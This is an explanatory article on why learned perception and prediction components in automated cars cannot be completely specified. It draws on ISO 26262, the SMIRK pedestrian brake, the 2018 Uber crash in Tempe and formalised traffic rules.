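# Why learned driving functions cannot be completely specified, and what partial specifications can do for their safety

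## What is a specification, and why does safety verification depend on one?

A specification is a statement of what a component must do. Safety engineers write the specification, build the software, and look for places where its behaviour differs from the specification. The specification has to cover inputs that nobody has listed individually, because a car in traffic will meet many of them.

Driving software usually has three stages. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar data into a description of the scene, such as a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, near the kerb. Prediction estimates where the people and vehicles in the scene will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks the car's own path and speed. For perception especially, developers train a model on examples instead of programming rules, largely because nobody knows how to write the rules out in full. A part of the software trained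 this way is called a learned component, and engineers have no complete specification, or statement of what it should do, to check it against. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) proposes that engineers write down whatever part of the specification they can and use it in training, in testing and on the road.

### One braking function, from hazard to test

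ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (second edition, 2018), is the main safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. Part of what falls outside that scope is covered by ISO 21448, for systems that are dangerous while working as designed, and ISO/PAS 8800, for artificial intelligence. ISO 26262 arranges development in the shape of a V. Engineers work down the left arm, refining a description of the function into increasingly detailed requirements, and write the software at the bottom. They then work up the right arm, testing the software level by level against the requirements on the opposite side.

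*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a pedestrian emergency brake together with its safety documents, so it is a convenient example to follow. The system, SMIRK, runs only in a simulator, where it drives at up to 70 km/h in clear daylight on an otherwise empty country road with at most one pedestrian. Although the team worked mainly from ISO 21448 and AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, they modelled their hazard workshop on ISO 26262, and their steps still map onto the V-model.

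The safety analysis begins with hazards, meaning states or events that can lead to a crash. The workshop found two kinds: SMIRK might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake hard when it should not, which the team calls ghost braking.

Under ISO 26262, engineers then rate the risk of each hazardous event by giving it an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Schildbach (2018) describes the calculation in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. Engineers score the severity of the harm from 0 to 3, exposure to the situation from 0 to 4, and how hard it would be for an average driver to avoid the harm from 0 to 3. If no score is zero, they add the three together. A sum of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Events with a lower sum or any score of zero need only ordinary quality management.

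Borg and colleagues described their two hazards in words. A missed pedestrian is very severe, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has practically no chance to counteract it. Suppose, for illustration, that both get the top scores for severity and exposure. With a controllability score of 1, the missed pedestrian totals 8, which is level B. With a controllability score of 3, ghost braking totals 10, which is level D. So ghost braking can require stricter treatment than a missed pedestrian. Each requirement further down the V inherits the highest level among the requirements it comes from, and that level determines how rigorous the engineers must be.

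For each hazardous event, the engineers set a safety goal, which is a top-level safety requirement for the vehicle. SMIRK's top-level requirement is to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This covers both missed pedestrians and false detections.

On the way down to software this becomes more concrete. The radar software computes the time to collision, assuming that car and object both keep their present motion. When that time drops below four seconds, the learned component must identify the object if it is a pedestrian, "in all valid scenarios", and it must reject input that does not resemble its training data. Then come numbers. Within 80 metres the component must reach an accuracy of 93 per cent and place the pedestrian to within 50 centimetres. Within 50 metres it may miss no more than 7 per cent. (At 70 km/h a car covers about 78 metres in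 four seconds, so 80 metres is roughly where the question first comes up for someone standing still.)

In the implementation, radar first finds an object on a collision course, and a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. Another network then checks whether the image is too different from the training images for the result to be reliable, and a few programmed rules catch impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. Finally, the car brakes at full power. The system has simple versions of all three stages of driving software, but only perception is learned. Prediction assumes constant motion, and planning is a single fixed decision.

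The team generated 4,928 simulated pedestrian scenarios for training and testing by placing each of eight human figures in 616 combinations of speed, direction and position. They also generated 100 scenarios with plain shapes such as cones and spheres. They trained the pedestrian detector on three adult figures and kept a different woman, a child and a construction worker for the final verification images.

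ISO 26262 defines verification as a "determination whether or not an examined object meets its specified requirements", as quoted in *Why is Safety at the Core of Software-Defined Vehicles?*, an explainer from the engineering firm LHP. Validation checks that the safety goals themselves are adequate and that the vehicle achieves them. Measuring whether SMIRK misses more than 7 per cent of pedestrians is therefore verification, while validation covers whether 7 per cent is tolerable and the choice of what to require in the first place. Borg and colleagues limited their requirements to upright pedestrians, so SMIRK could pass every verification test and still drive over someone lying in the road. The textbook chapter *Safety* points out that mathematical proof does not remove this problem, because the requirements may be incomplete or the assumptions about the environment wrong.

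A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case for SMIRK's learned component draws on 34 items, from the hazard-derived requirements to the test logs. A reader should be able to trace a test result back to a software requirement, then to the safety goal, and then to the hazard.

Each step of that trace compares one thing with a written statement one level up. Following a 2012 analysis by Spanfelner and colleagues, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) pointed out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the standard assumes engineers have fully specified each component's behaviour, so that they can verify each refinement. Engineers can do this for SMIRK's radar software, because the time to collision has a formula they can check the code against. The trace for the pedestrian detector stops at the words "identify pedestrians".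 Nobody has written a more detailed statement of which arrays of pixels count as a pedestrian, because human categories of that sort are hard to put into rules. The simulator's labels for individual images are used in place of such a statement.

### Conditions on inputs and outputs

Salay and Czarnecki give the idea of a specification a precise form. Treat the component as a function $F$ that turns an input $I$ into an output $F(I)$. A specification is then a pair of conditions. The precondition, *pre*, picks out the legal inputs, and the postcondition, *post*, constrains what the function may return for them:

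$$\forall I:\; I \vDash pre \;\Rightarrow\; (I, F(I)) \vDash post$$

A function meets its specification if, for every input that satisfies *pre*, the input and its output together satisfy *post*. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input. A partial specification must also allow at least one output for each legal input, but it can allow several.

SMIRK has examples of both complete and partial specifications. In the first example, the input is an object's distance $d$ and closing speed $v$, with the precondition that $v$ is greater than zero. The postcondition is that the output is "yes" exactly when $d/v$ is less than four seconds. This specification is complete because every legal input has one permitted answer. The requirement on position is partial. If a pedestrian is within 80 metres, the reported position must be within 50 centimetres of the true one, so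 any answer in a disc a metre across is permitted.

The 93 per cent accuracy requirement fits neither definition. It constrains an average over many images, so a function can meet it and still give a wrong answer on any particular one. The requirement is a useful target, but it can be traced only weakly to a hazard, because a hazard occurs on a particular image.

What about the training set? It does, after all, pair inputs with correct outputs. Take one with two lines:

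```
image 1 (man crossing the road)  ->  yes
image 2 (empty road)             ->  no
```

Now the camera delivers image 3, a child at the kerb. Both "yes" and "no" are consistent with the two lines, so the list isn't a complete specification of a pedestrian detector. It isn't a partial one either, because it doesn't constrain the answer for image 3 or any other image outside the list.

The list would formally count as complete if someone chose the precondition "the input is image 1 or image 2", because it would then fix one output for every legal input. But no car needs that function, since the camera will almost certainly never deliver either image again. Salay and Czarnecki therefore also require a specification to be an abstraction of a large, possibly infinite, set of cases. Adding more images to the list does not solve the problem, because SMIRK's camera has 752 by 480 pixels and can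 produce vastly more distinct pictures than any data set will hold. Successful training does not count as verification either. A trained model agrees with its training set by construction, as far as the model and the learning algorithm allow, so this agreement is no evidence that the model is correct on an image outside that set.

### Two things "complete" can mean

Salay and Czarnecki also use "complete" more loosely when they write that a safety case must show the set of hazards and safety requirements to be "adequately complete". There they are concerned that something dangerous has been missed. To avoid confusing the two meanings, it is easiest to reserve "complete" for a specification that fixes one output for each input, and to call a specification that rules out every unsafe output "sufficient for safety".

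Write $A(I)$ for the set of outputs that the specification allows on input $I$, and $U(I)$ for the set of outputs that would be unsafe. Then

- a specification is complete if $A(I)$ has exactly one member for every legal input;
- it is sufficient for safety if $A(I)$ and $U(I)$ have no member in common, for every input the car can actually meet.

Completeness and safety do not imply each other. Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h and a pedestrian is standing in the road 60 metres ahead. The car can stop in time by braking gently now, or by waiting a second and braking harder. A specification that permits both is incomplete, but that does not make it less safe. SMIRK's four-second rule is complete, yet it can be dangerously late. The rule assumes constant motion, so someone waiting at the kerb who is about to step out does not count as being on a collision course, and the only permitted answer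 is "no".

Driving nearly always offers many acceptable paths, so a planning specification can be incomplete and still sufficient for safety, provided its constraints exclude every unsafe path. A perception specification can leave less open. A pedestrian detector has only two possible answers, so excluding an unsafe one determines the other. Answering "no" is unsafe when a person is in front of the car, because the detector misses a pedestrian, and answering "yes" to a traffic cone is unsafe because it causes ghost braking. For objects on a collision course, a specification that is sufficient for safety therefore has to determine the answer in practically every case, which makes it complete for those objects as well. It can leave the answer open for the remaining images, where the radar detects nothing in the way and a wrong answer has no effect on the brakes.

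### How many checks survive without a specification

Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure how much ISO 26262 depends on specifications. They counted 83 methods in the software part of the 2011 edition. Judging by the category names, 41 of these are verification or testing methods, and the scores below cover only those. The rest are coding guidelines, notations, design principles and fault-tolerance techniques.

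They asked which methods engineers could still use under two conditions. In one, there is no specification, but the implementation is interpretable, meaning that a person can read it and follow how it reaches its output. In the other, there is a specification and the implementation is unreadable, as a neural network largely is. For each safety integrity level $a$ the score is

$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_{m} C(m)\, R(m,a)}{\sum_{m} R(m,a)}$$

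where $C(m)$ is 1 if method $m$ remains applicable and 0 if it does not. The weight $R(m,a)$ is 2 for a method that the standard highly recommends at that level and 1 for one that it merely recommends. Suppose there were three methods with weights 2, 2 and 1, and only one of the heavier ones survived. The score would be 2/5, or 0.40, although just one method in three is left. Salay and Czarnecki then averaged the scores over the four levels, which differed very little from one another.

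| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, implementation not interpretable | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The 0.97 makes sense because a tester can feed in an input and compare the output with what the specification allows, without looking inside the software. Without a specification, there is nothing to compare the output with, and about half of the testing methods, by weight, can't be used. Unreadable software hinders verification more than testing, since verification methods like inspection and walk-through consist of people reading the implementation.

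The table has no row for systems with neither a complete specification nor an interpretable implementation, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians. But any method that works with neither would also work with one of them, so the table implies that the shares for such a network can't exceed 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

These numbers depend on Salay and Czarnecki's judgment of which methods remain applicable, and other engineers might judge differently. Even the number of methods depends on how one counts; in 2017 Salay and colleagues found 75 in the same edition of the standard. That earlier assessment also had a middle category for techniques that engineers could use on a learned component after some adaptation, including the walk-through of a neural network. A score of 1 or 0 can't represent such cases. The shares of methods also don't measure risk, because the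 weights reflect how strongly the standard recommends a method, not how many dangerous faults it finds. The second decimal place means little, but the gap between 0.52 and 0.97 is large enough to remain despite considerable disagreement about individual methods. It supports the modest claim that testing in the style of ISO 26262 depends heavily on having something written down to test against.

Salay and Czarnecki proposed rewriting the standard's rule on software safety requirements. For a learned component, engineers would have to supply the strongest partial specification they can find, along with requirements for the training and testing data.

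## Why can perception and prediction not be specified completely?

A complete specification for a pedestrian detector is easy to write if it does not have to be correct. "Answer yes to every image" fixes one output for every input, but a car built to it would brake constantly. Engineers lack a complete specification that is also correct, one that permits only "yes" when a pedestrian is in front of the camera and only "no" otherwise. Salay and Czarnecki ask for partial specifications because they doubt that anyone can provide this.

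The arguments for doubting that perception and prediction can be specified completely vary in strength. Some show only that writing a complete specification is impracticable, because it would take too much work or require knowledge that nobody has yet. Others show that no specification could be right in every case, however long engineers worked on it. Better sensors and models can help only with the practical difficulties.

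### The word "pedestrian"

The natural way to specify a detector is to define what it detects. A strict definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions, which every member of the category meets and nothing else does. For example, a whole number is even exactly when it is divisible by two. Defining "pedestrian" as "a person on foot" is a start, but it leaves out people in wheelchairs, whom the car must also avoid hitting.

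Research on human categories suggests that this difficulty is common. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people consider some members of a category more typical than others, such as a robin compared with a penguin in the category of birds. When she and Carolyn Mervis asked people to list the attributes of members of categories such as furniture, they found few attributes that all members shared. Instead, each member shared some attributes with some of the others. The linguist George Lakoff built on this work in *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987). One of his examples is "mother", which can mean the woman who gave birth to a child, supplied the egg or brings the child up. These are usually the same person, but people still use the word when they are not, and no single condition covers every use.

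The fact that people rank some examples of a category above others doesn't prove that the category lacks a definition. Most people would call 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, yet "odd" has an exact definition. People also use rules some of the time. *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* (Rouder and Ratcliff, 2006) reviewed experiments on whether people sort things by abstract rules or by comparing them with remembered examples. The data did not support either theory exclusively. Participants used rules when the items were easy to confuse and compared them with remembered examples when they were distinct. That fits Salay and Czarnecki's claim that rules can specify human categories only in part. But the experiments concern how people sort things, and engineers might still write a rule that nobody uses in daily life.

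Teams that label training images do this. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) discusses a rule that counts a person as a pedestrian, rather than a rider of a bicycle, motorbike or scooter, if at least one foot is on the ground. Someone pushing a bicycle is therefore a pedestrian. Applied literally, the rule also makes a cyclist a pedestrian when she puts a foot down at a red light, and a rider again when she sets off. This odd boundary need not be dangerous if the car behaves safely towards people on both sides of it. Other images are ambiguous even though the rule is clear, because visibility is too poor for an annotator to tell whether the person meets it.

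The argument from categories shows that complete specification is impracticable. Nobody has found a definition of "pedestrian" that matches ordinary use, although a developer can impose one. Better sensors would hardly weaken the argument, because the difficulty is in deciding what the word covers. A better model might reproduce people's labels more faithfully, but engineers would still have no definition to check it against.

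### From words to pixels

Suppose the engineers have imposed their definition. The detector still receives an array of pixels, and someone has to connect the words of the definition to that array. Salay and Czarnecki illustrate the difficulty with a description of a standing person, which they put into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties:

$$
\begin{aligned}
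Ped1(I) \equiv\; & Object(I) \wedge \exists\, l, l', t, a, a', h \in I \cdot\; Leg(l) \wedge Leg(l') \wedge Torso(t) \\
& \wedge Arm(a) \wedge Arm(a') \wedge Head(h) \\
& \wedge Connected(l, l', t, a, a') \wedge l \neq l' \wedge a \neq a'
\end{aligned}
$$

In words, the image $I$ shows an object with two different legs, a torso, two different arms and a head, suitably connected. (The formula omits the standing posture, and its list of connected parts lacks the head, but both would be easy to add.) Salay and Czarnecki intend the formula to cover only some pedestrians, so the person in the wheelchair is not a counterexample.

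To check whether a particular image satisfies the formula, software has to decide which groups of pixels satisfy $Leg$, and nobody has a complete rule for legs either. This is the grounding problem. The formula defines a term that lacks a complete definition by using four others that also lack one. Engineers could define a leg as a thigh, a shin and a foot, but then they would need a rule for thighs, including thighs under a long coat. The chain of definitions ends only at something the sensor measures directly or at a detector trained on examples. If it ends at a trained detector, the specification contains a learned component with its own errors.

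Salay and Czarnecki suggest a partial solution: using a specification language better suited to images than logic is. They point to the Deformable Part Model, an older method of detecting people that represents the body as an adjustable arrangement of parts. A computer can compare this arrangement with pixels. Developers still train part of the model on examples, but Salay and Czarnecki accept it as a specification language because people can interpret it. This is reasonable, but engineers then have to establish by testing that the trained parts match real limbs.

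The grounding problem is again a practical obstacle to a complete specification, not an impossibility in principle. A camera can deliver only finitely many images, so in theory a table could list an answer for each. Nobody will write that table, because even with 752 by 480 pixels and only 256 shades of grey, as in the simulated pedestrian brake SMIRK, the number of possible images has about 869,000 digits. The argument doesn't rule out a short rule that would do the same job, but nobody has found one. This time, better sensors do weaken the obstacle. Lidar measures distance, which gives terms such as "ten metres ahead" a direct meaning, and Salay and Czarnecki think that engineers could therefore specify obstacle detection precisely. Lidar doesn't give "leg" a direct meaning. Better models can find legs more reliably, which makes the formula more useful, but it still depends on training.

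### Three ways for a model to be insufficient

In 2012, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD and the car-parts supplier Bosch made a more general argument. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* examines how engineers turn a safety goal into a specification. For example, one goal is that a car must prevent unintended emergency braking. To make it testable, engineers might refine it to "the emergency brake must not be activated if no obstacle is detected". This step already relies on a model of the world, in which braking counts as unintended when there is no obstacle.

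Models of a car's physics are complete enough to derive a complete specification for anti-lock brakes and stability control. A system that reacts to traffic must also interpret its surroundings and predict what will happen next. Spanfelner and colleagues argue that it must do so with insufficient models, which simplify the environment or rest on samples of it and are therefore wrong in some relevant situations.

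An oversimplified model treats two things as the same when the system ought to distinguish them. Spanfelner and colleagues give the example of an airbag, which should open in an accident and stay shut otherwise. Its designers modelled an accident as an acceleration above a threshold in a certain direction. A pothole produced such an acceleration and set the airbag off, in a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009. According to Spanfelner and colleagues, the specification was complete and the designers had implemented it correctly, but it was wrong about potholes.

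The logic can be put in one line. Write $w$ for a situation on the road and $s(w)$ for what the sensors deliver in that situation. The software's output depends only on the sensor reading, so

$$s(w_1) = s(w_2) \;\Rightarrow\; F(s(w_1)) = F(s(w_2))$$

If a crash $w_1$ and a pothole $w_2$ produce the same sensor readings, the airbag opens in both cases or in neither, so no specification written in terms of those readings can require the right response to both. This limit depends on the set of sensors, and adding a sensor whose readings differ between the two situations removes it for that pair. The limit may also matter little. Spanfelner and colleagues say that, for airbags, the ambiguous readings usually lie in a narrow band around the threshold and have no practical significance.

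A probabilistic model adds indicators that make a conclusion more likely but not certain. Engineers then need to know how often the combined evidence misleads the system. ISO 26262 uses probabilities of this kind only for random hardware failures, where manufacturers have enough data to trust the rates. In 2012, there was no commonly accepted data for errors of interpretation. This is a practical problem that more data would reduce.

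Learned components belong to the last type, the underspecified model. Engineers know that every image has a correct label, but they have labels for only a sample, and a learning method generalises from that sample to the rest. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a straight line fitted to points from a sine curve. Between −0.5 and 0.5 the line $y = x$ stays within about 0.02 of the curve, but at $x = 3$ the line gives 3 and the sine is 0.14. No choice of slope and intercept would make a straight line follow the whole curve, and engineers couldn't detect the problem from the sample alone. A modern neural network is flexible enough to fit a sine curve, but the points between −0.5 and 0.5 still don't determine what it should return at 3.

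Underspecified models also break the chain of refinement in ISO 26262. For the airbag, developers refine the safety goal into a threshold and the threshold into code, so anyone can dispute the threshold before the code is written. For a learned detector, the refinement stops at the system's safety requirements. The software requirements below them are generic, and ask only that developers build a certain kind of network and implement the learning algorithm correctly. The network becomes a pedestrian detector only through training, after much of the software has been built. Tests of its parts can show that each artificial neuron computes correctly, but not whether the network fails to detect children.

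Spanfelner and colleagues conclude that classic verification becomes "largely ineffective with respect to safety goals". They say engineers can estimate in advance the effect of an oversimplified model, such as the airbag threshold, but not that of an underspecified one. A more accurate network doesn't solve this problem, because developers would still have built it from samples. Even so, the argument shows only that complete specification is impracticable. On their account, a correct relation between images and labels exists but is too complex for anyone to write down.

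### A radar that takes cans for cars

Spanfelner and colleagues' longest example is an emergency brake that uses only radar. It should brake if and only if a collision with another vehicle is unavoidable or the situation is sufficiently hazardous. They concentrate on preventing the system from braking without cause, because the car behind may then run into the braking car.

The system has to recognise vehicles, which it represents as patterns of radar reflections. A drink can or a gully cover, the metal lid over a street drain, can produce a pattern that resembles a car's, because the radar in the example doesn't measure height. The engineers could restrict the function to moving objects, but then it would no longer brake for a stationary car. Spanfelner and colleagues favour a statistical remedy, which is to estimate how rarely a can lies at an angle and distance that make it resemble a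 car, and to accept the remaining risk if it is small enough.

A better sensor, such as one that measures height, would distinguish most cans from cars. Spanfelner and colleagues reply that the problem would return with other objects, such as the dummy cars that developers use in trials, which look like cars to the sensor but do no damage in a collision. This example shows that some errors will remain with any realistic set of sensors, but it is little evidence of how many, because dummy cars are rare on public roads. They also argue that every detector involves a trade-off, in which a setting that catches more real objects also lets through more false ones. They concede that engineers can improve the trade-off but think it never disappears. Both arguments support the claim that perception can't be perfect, but neither shows that its errors must stay frequent enough to matter.

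The harder part of the example is predicting when a collision becomes unavoidable. A system restricted to physics can classify a collision as unavoidable only once no manoeuvre by either driver could prevent it. Spanfelner and colleagues put that moment at several hundred milliseconds before impact, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose a car is closing at 50 km/h on a slower one, and the tyres allow both cars to brake or swerve at up to 8 m/s².

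- Braking alone can prevent the crash until $v/2a$ before impact, which is 0.87 seconds.
- Moving two metres sideways takes $\sqrt{2d/a}$, or 0.71 seconds, so a swerve can still succeed after braking has become useless.
- If the other driver swerves the opposite way, each car has to move only one metre, which takes 0.5 seconds.

The crash is certain only in the last half second. If the system waits until then and brakes at full force, the cars still collide at about 33 km/h. To be of much use, it has to act earlier, which requires assumptions about reaction times, tyre condition and what other drivers will do. These assumptions will sometimes be false. For example, the system may brake on the assumption that the driver ahead will stay in lane, but that driver pulls aside at the last moment and the braking turns out to be unnecessary.

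A better sensor does little to help with prediction. A driver may pull aside in one case and stay put in another even though the present scene is identical, so no single predicted path is right for both. A specification that requires the true future path is impossible to meet, even in principle, whenever that path depends on a decision the driver has not yet made. A specification could instead require the system to predict every physically possible path. This would be correct, but the car would have to treat everyone on the kerb as about to step out.

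Better models can narrow the range of paths a pedestrian is likely to take. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) presents a data set that records each pedestrian's surroundings as well as their movements, because a nearby bus stop or crossing can explain a sudden change of direction that otherwise looks random. A model can learn to use such visible causes, but some changes of mind give no visible sign until the person moves.

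### Situations that nobody listed

A public road is also an open environment, so nobody can draw up a final list of what may happen there. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) concludes that a complex system in such an environment will never be perfectly valid, and that developers can't establish its validity once and for all before release. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) illustrates how varied events can be, with observations of people and a vehicle in areas that both use. Pedestrians were busy with personal devices in 29 interactions, and some children behaved less predictably. Three people talked to the driver, and one of them was giving away free baked goods.

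The consequences for specifications are less clear. A specification is supposed to cover cases that nobody has listed. A rule about objects on a collision course, for example, also applies to a person handing out buns. A new situation causes trouble only when it falls outside the terms of the specification or makes one of its assumptions false. Rental e-scooters did both when they spread through cities in the late 2010s, because their riders stand upright like pedestrians but move much faster. Engineers can't prove, even in principle, that no such surprises remain, but this doesn't mean that every specification they write must fail. Sharper sensors will mostly show surprises more clearly, while more varied driving data and models that generalise better will make them rarer.

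The best-known case is the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) at night when its radar first detected a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car struck her less than six seconds later. The NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructed what the software had recorded:

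| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
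| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, normally had the goal of travelling along that lane, while an object in the class "other" had no goal. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as new. The woman was walking across the road throughout, but after each change the software no longer used the positions that showed her crossing.

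The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could predict such a path from a pedestrian's speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. In one passage of its report, the NTSB attributes that failure to the missing provision for jaywalkers, but its later analysis lists the unstable labels, the lost history and the missing goal as separate weaknesses. The later account fits better with the software's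 ability to recognise pedestrians in general.

The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk of someone crossing where the Tempe crash happened. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Their operators had occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and their training covered it. The city had put up signs against crossing at the crash site, where a decorative brick pattern on the median looked like a path. The crash is better evidence that categories are hard to define than that roads produce situations nobody can foresee. Someone walking beside a bicycle is a pedestrian under the one-foot rule, but she is close to counting as a rider, and Uber's software predicted her path differently depending on how it classified her.

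The woman might have survived despite the missing definition. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency brake while its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with that brake active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse.

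After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a test in which Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new version. Uber reported that the new version classified the woman correctly about 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber had also made other changes, so it is unclear how much the retained positions contributed. But a requirement to retain them does not need a definition of a pedestrian, and Uber could have written it before the crash.

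## Can traffic rules or a narrower task make the specification complete?

A requirement to keep an object's earlier positions is easy to write because it concerns only things the software can measure and store. People who think a complete specification is within reach can also point to traffic law, which already sets out what drivers must do. Much of it concerns distances, speeds and signals rather than the definition of a person. They can add that when a task depends on a category that is hard to define, engineers can often choose an easier task. A car that keeps to motorways and stops for anything solid needs far fewer definitions than one that drives everywhere and has to tell people from traffic cones.

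### The law on following distance, as a formula

Section 4 of the German road traffic regulations normally requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead, even if it brakes suddenly. Unlike a judge, who can apply this rule after a crash, software has to apply it beforehand, so it needs to know how hard each car can brake and how quickly the one behind will react. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, suggest that the rules are vague because courts have to decide cases even when evidence is lacking. An automated car records the traffic around it, so it could use a more precise rule.

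Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has worked on such rules for years. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They first wrote the rules using vague terms such as "maintaining safe distance", then defined each term as a condition on position, velocity and acceleration. Isabelle then generated code that checks whether a drive complies with the rules. The proofs show that the code correctly checks the formal rules, but not that the formal rules mean the same as the law.

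That is a question for lawyers, so Maierhofer and colleagues added a step they can check. They collected statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, and restated each rule in precise ordinary language before writing the formula. They used temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. Their rule on following distance is

$$
\begin{aligned}
G\big(\, & \mathit{same\_lane}(ego, o) \wedge \mathit{in\_front}(ego, o) \\
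& \wedge \neg O_{[0,t_c]}\big(\mathit{cut\_in}(o, ego) \wedge P(\neg\, \mathit{cut\_in}(o, ego))\big) \\
& \Rightarrow \mathit{keeps\_safe\_distance}(ego, o)\,\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *ego* is the automated car and *o* is any other vehicle. $G$ means "at every moment", $O$ means "at least once in the last $t_c$ seconds", and $P$ means "at the previous time step". A cut-in has just begun if it is happening now but was not one step ago. The rule requires the car to keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle began cutting in during the last $t_c$ seconds. Maierhofer and colleagues set $t_c$ to three seconds, which gives the car time to fall back.

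Each term has its own definition. A vehicle is in front if its rear bumper is further along the road than the car's front bumper. The safe distance is

$$d_{safe} = \frac{v_{ego}^2}{2 b_{ego}} - \frac{v_o^2}{2 b_o} + v_{ego}\, t_d$$

where $b_{ego}$ and $b_o$ are the hardest braking that each vehicle can manage and $t_d$ is the reaction time.

This is much better than the logical description of a pedestrian, which could not be completed because it needed a definition of "leg". Here the definitions end at positions, speeds and lane boundaries, which sensors and maps can largely supply. The software still has to detect the other vehicle, but it doesn't have to identify what type of vehicle it is.

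However, the law does not specify the numbers needed to calculate a safe distance. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed braking of 10 m/s² for the automated car and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead, and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. With both vehicles at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the safe distance is only about 7 metres. German learner drivers are taught a rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speedometer reading, which would give 36 metres.

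When the group checked its rules against motorway recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, only 63 per cent kept the safe distance throughout, about 78 per cent kept to the speed limit, and 37 per cent obeyed every rule in the test. A 7-metre gap is not a strict requirement, so many of the violations probably come from drivers closing in on slower traffic, where the formula requires more. A car doing 35 m/s behind one doing 25 m/s must keep 42 metres away. The recordings came from a drone, which sees every vehicle from above, while a car applying the same rule would have to rely on its own, worse view.

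### How much of the law exists in this form

The interstate paper sets out nine rules. They cover following distance, unnecessary braking, speed, impeding traffic, stopping, overtaking on the right, reversing and U-turns, the emergency lane in a traffic jam, and making room for merging vehicles. Interstates have no intersections, and traffic in the two directions is physically separated.

Intersections are harder. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) formalised five rules, for stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. They note that mistakes over priority caused 17.6 per cent of car accidents in Germany in 2019, and mistakes in turning, reversing or joining traffic another 18.9 per cent, compared with 16.1 per cent for insufficient distance and 10.8 per cent for inappropriate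 speed.

Several of these rules forbid a car to "endanger" another, and the paper defines that word exactly. A car in the shared part of an intersection endangers another if it makes the other brake at 1 m/s² or more from within 15 metres, or if the other will reach the shared part within a second. If the other vehicle is already there, the car must leave half a second after the other has gone. These thresholds are sensible, but the statute would support two seconds and 20 metres equally well.

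The five rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trains, signals from police officers and intersections where something blocks the view. Maierhofer and colleagues say they limited the traffic participants and road layouts for lack of space, and they plan to add pedestrians and cyclists. Still, the omitted cases include those where perception is most difficult.

The remaining work looks large but finite. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) reported that the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy, used about 15 rules in a limited area. They estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. In their survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser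 and Knoll (2025) found that researchers often start with a subset because encoding a whole traffic code is laborious. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes using large language models to derive the requirements from legal texts. This could save much of the labour, although someone would still have to check the results. A single left turn can involve signals, road markings and right-of-way rules at once, and the requirements vary by jurisdiction.

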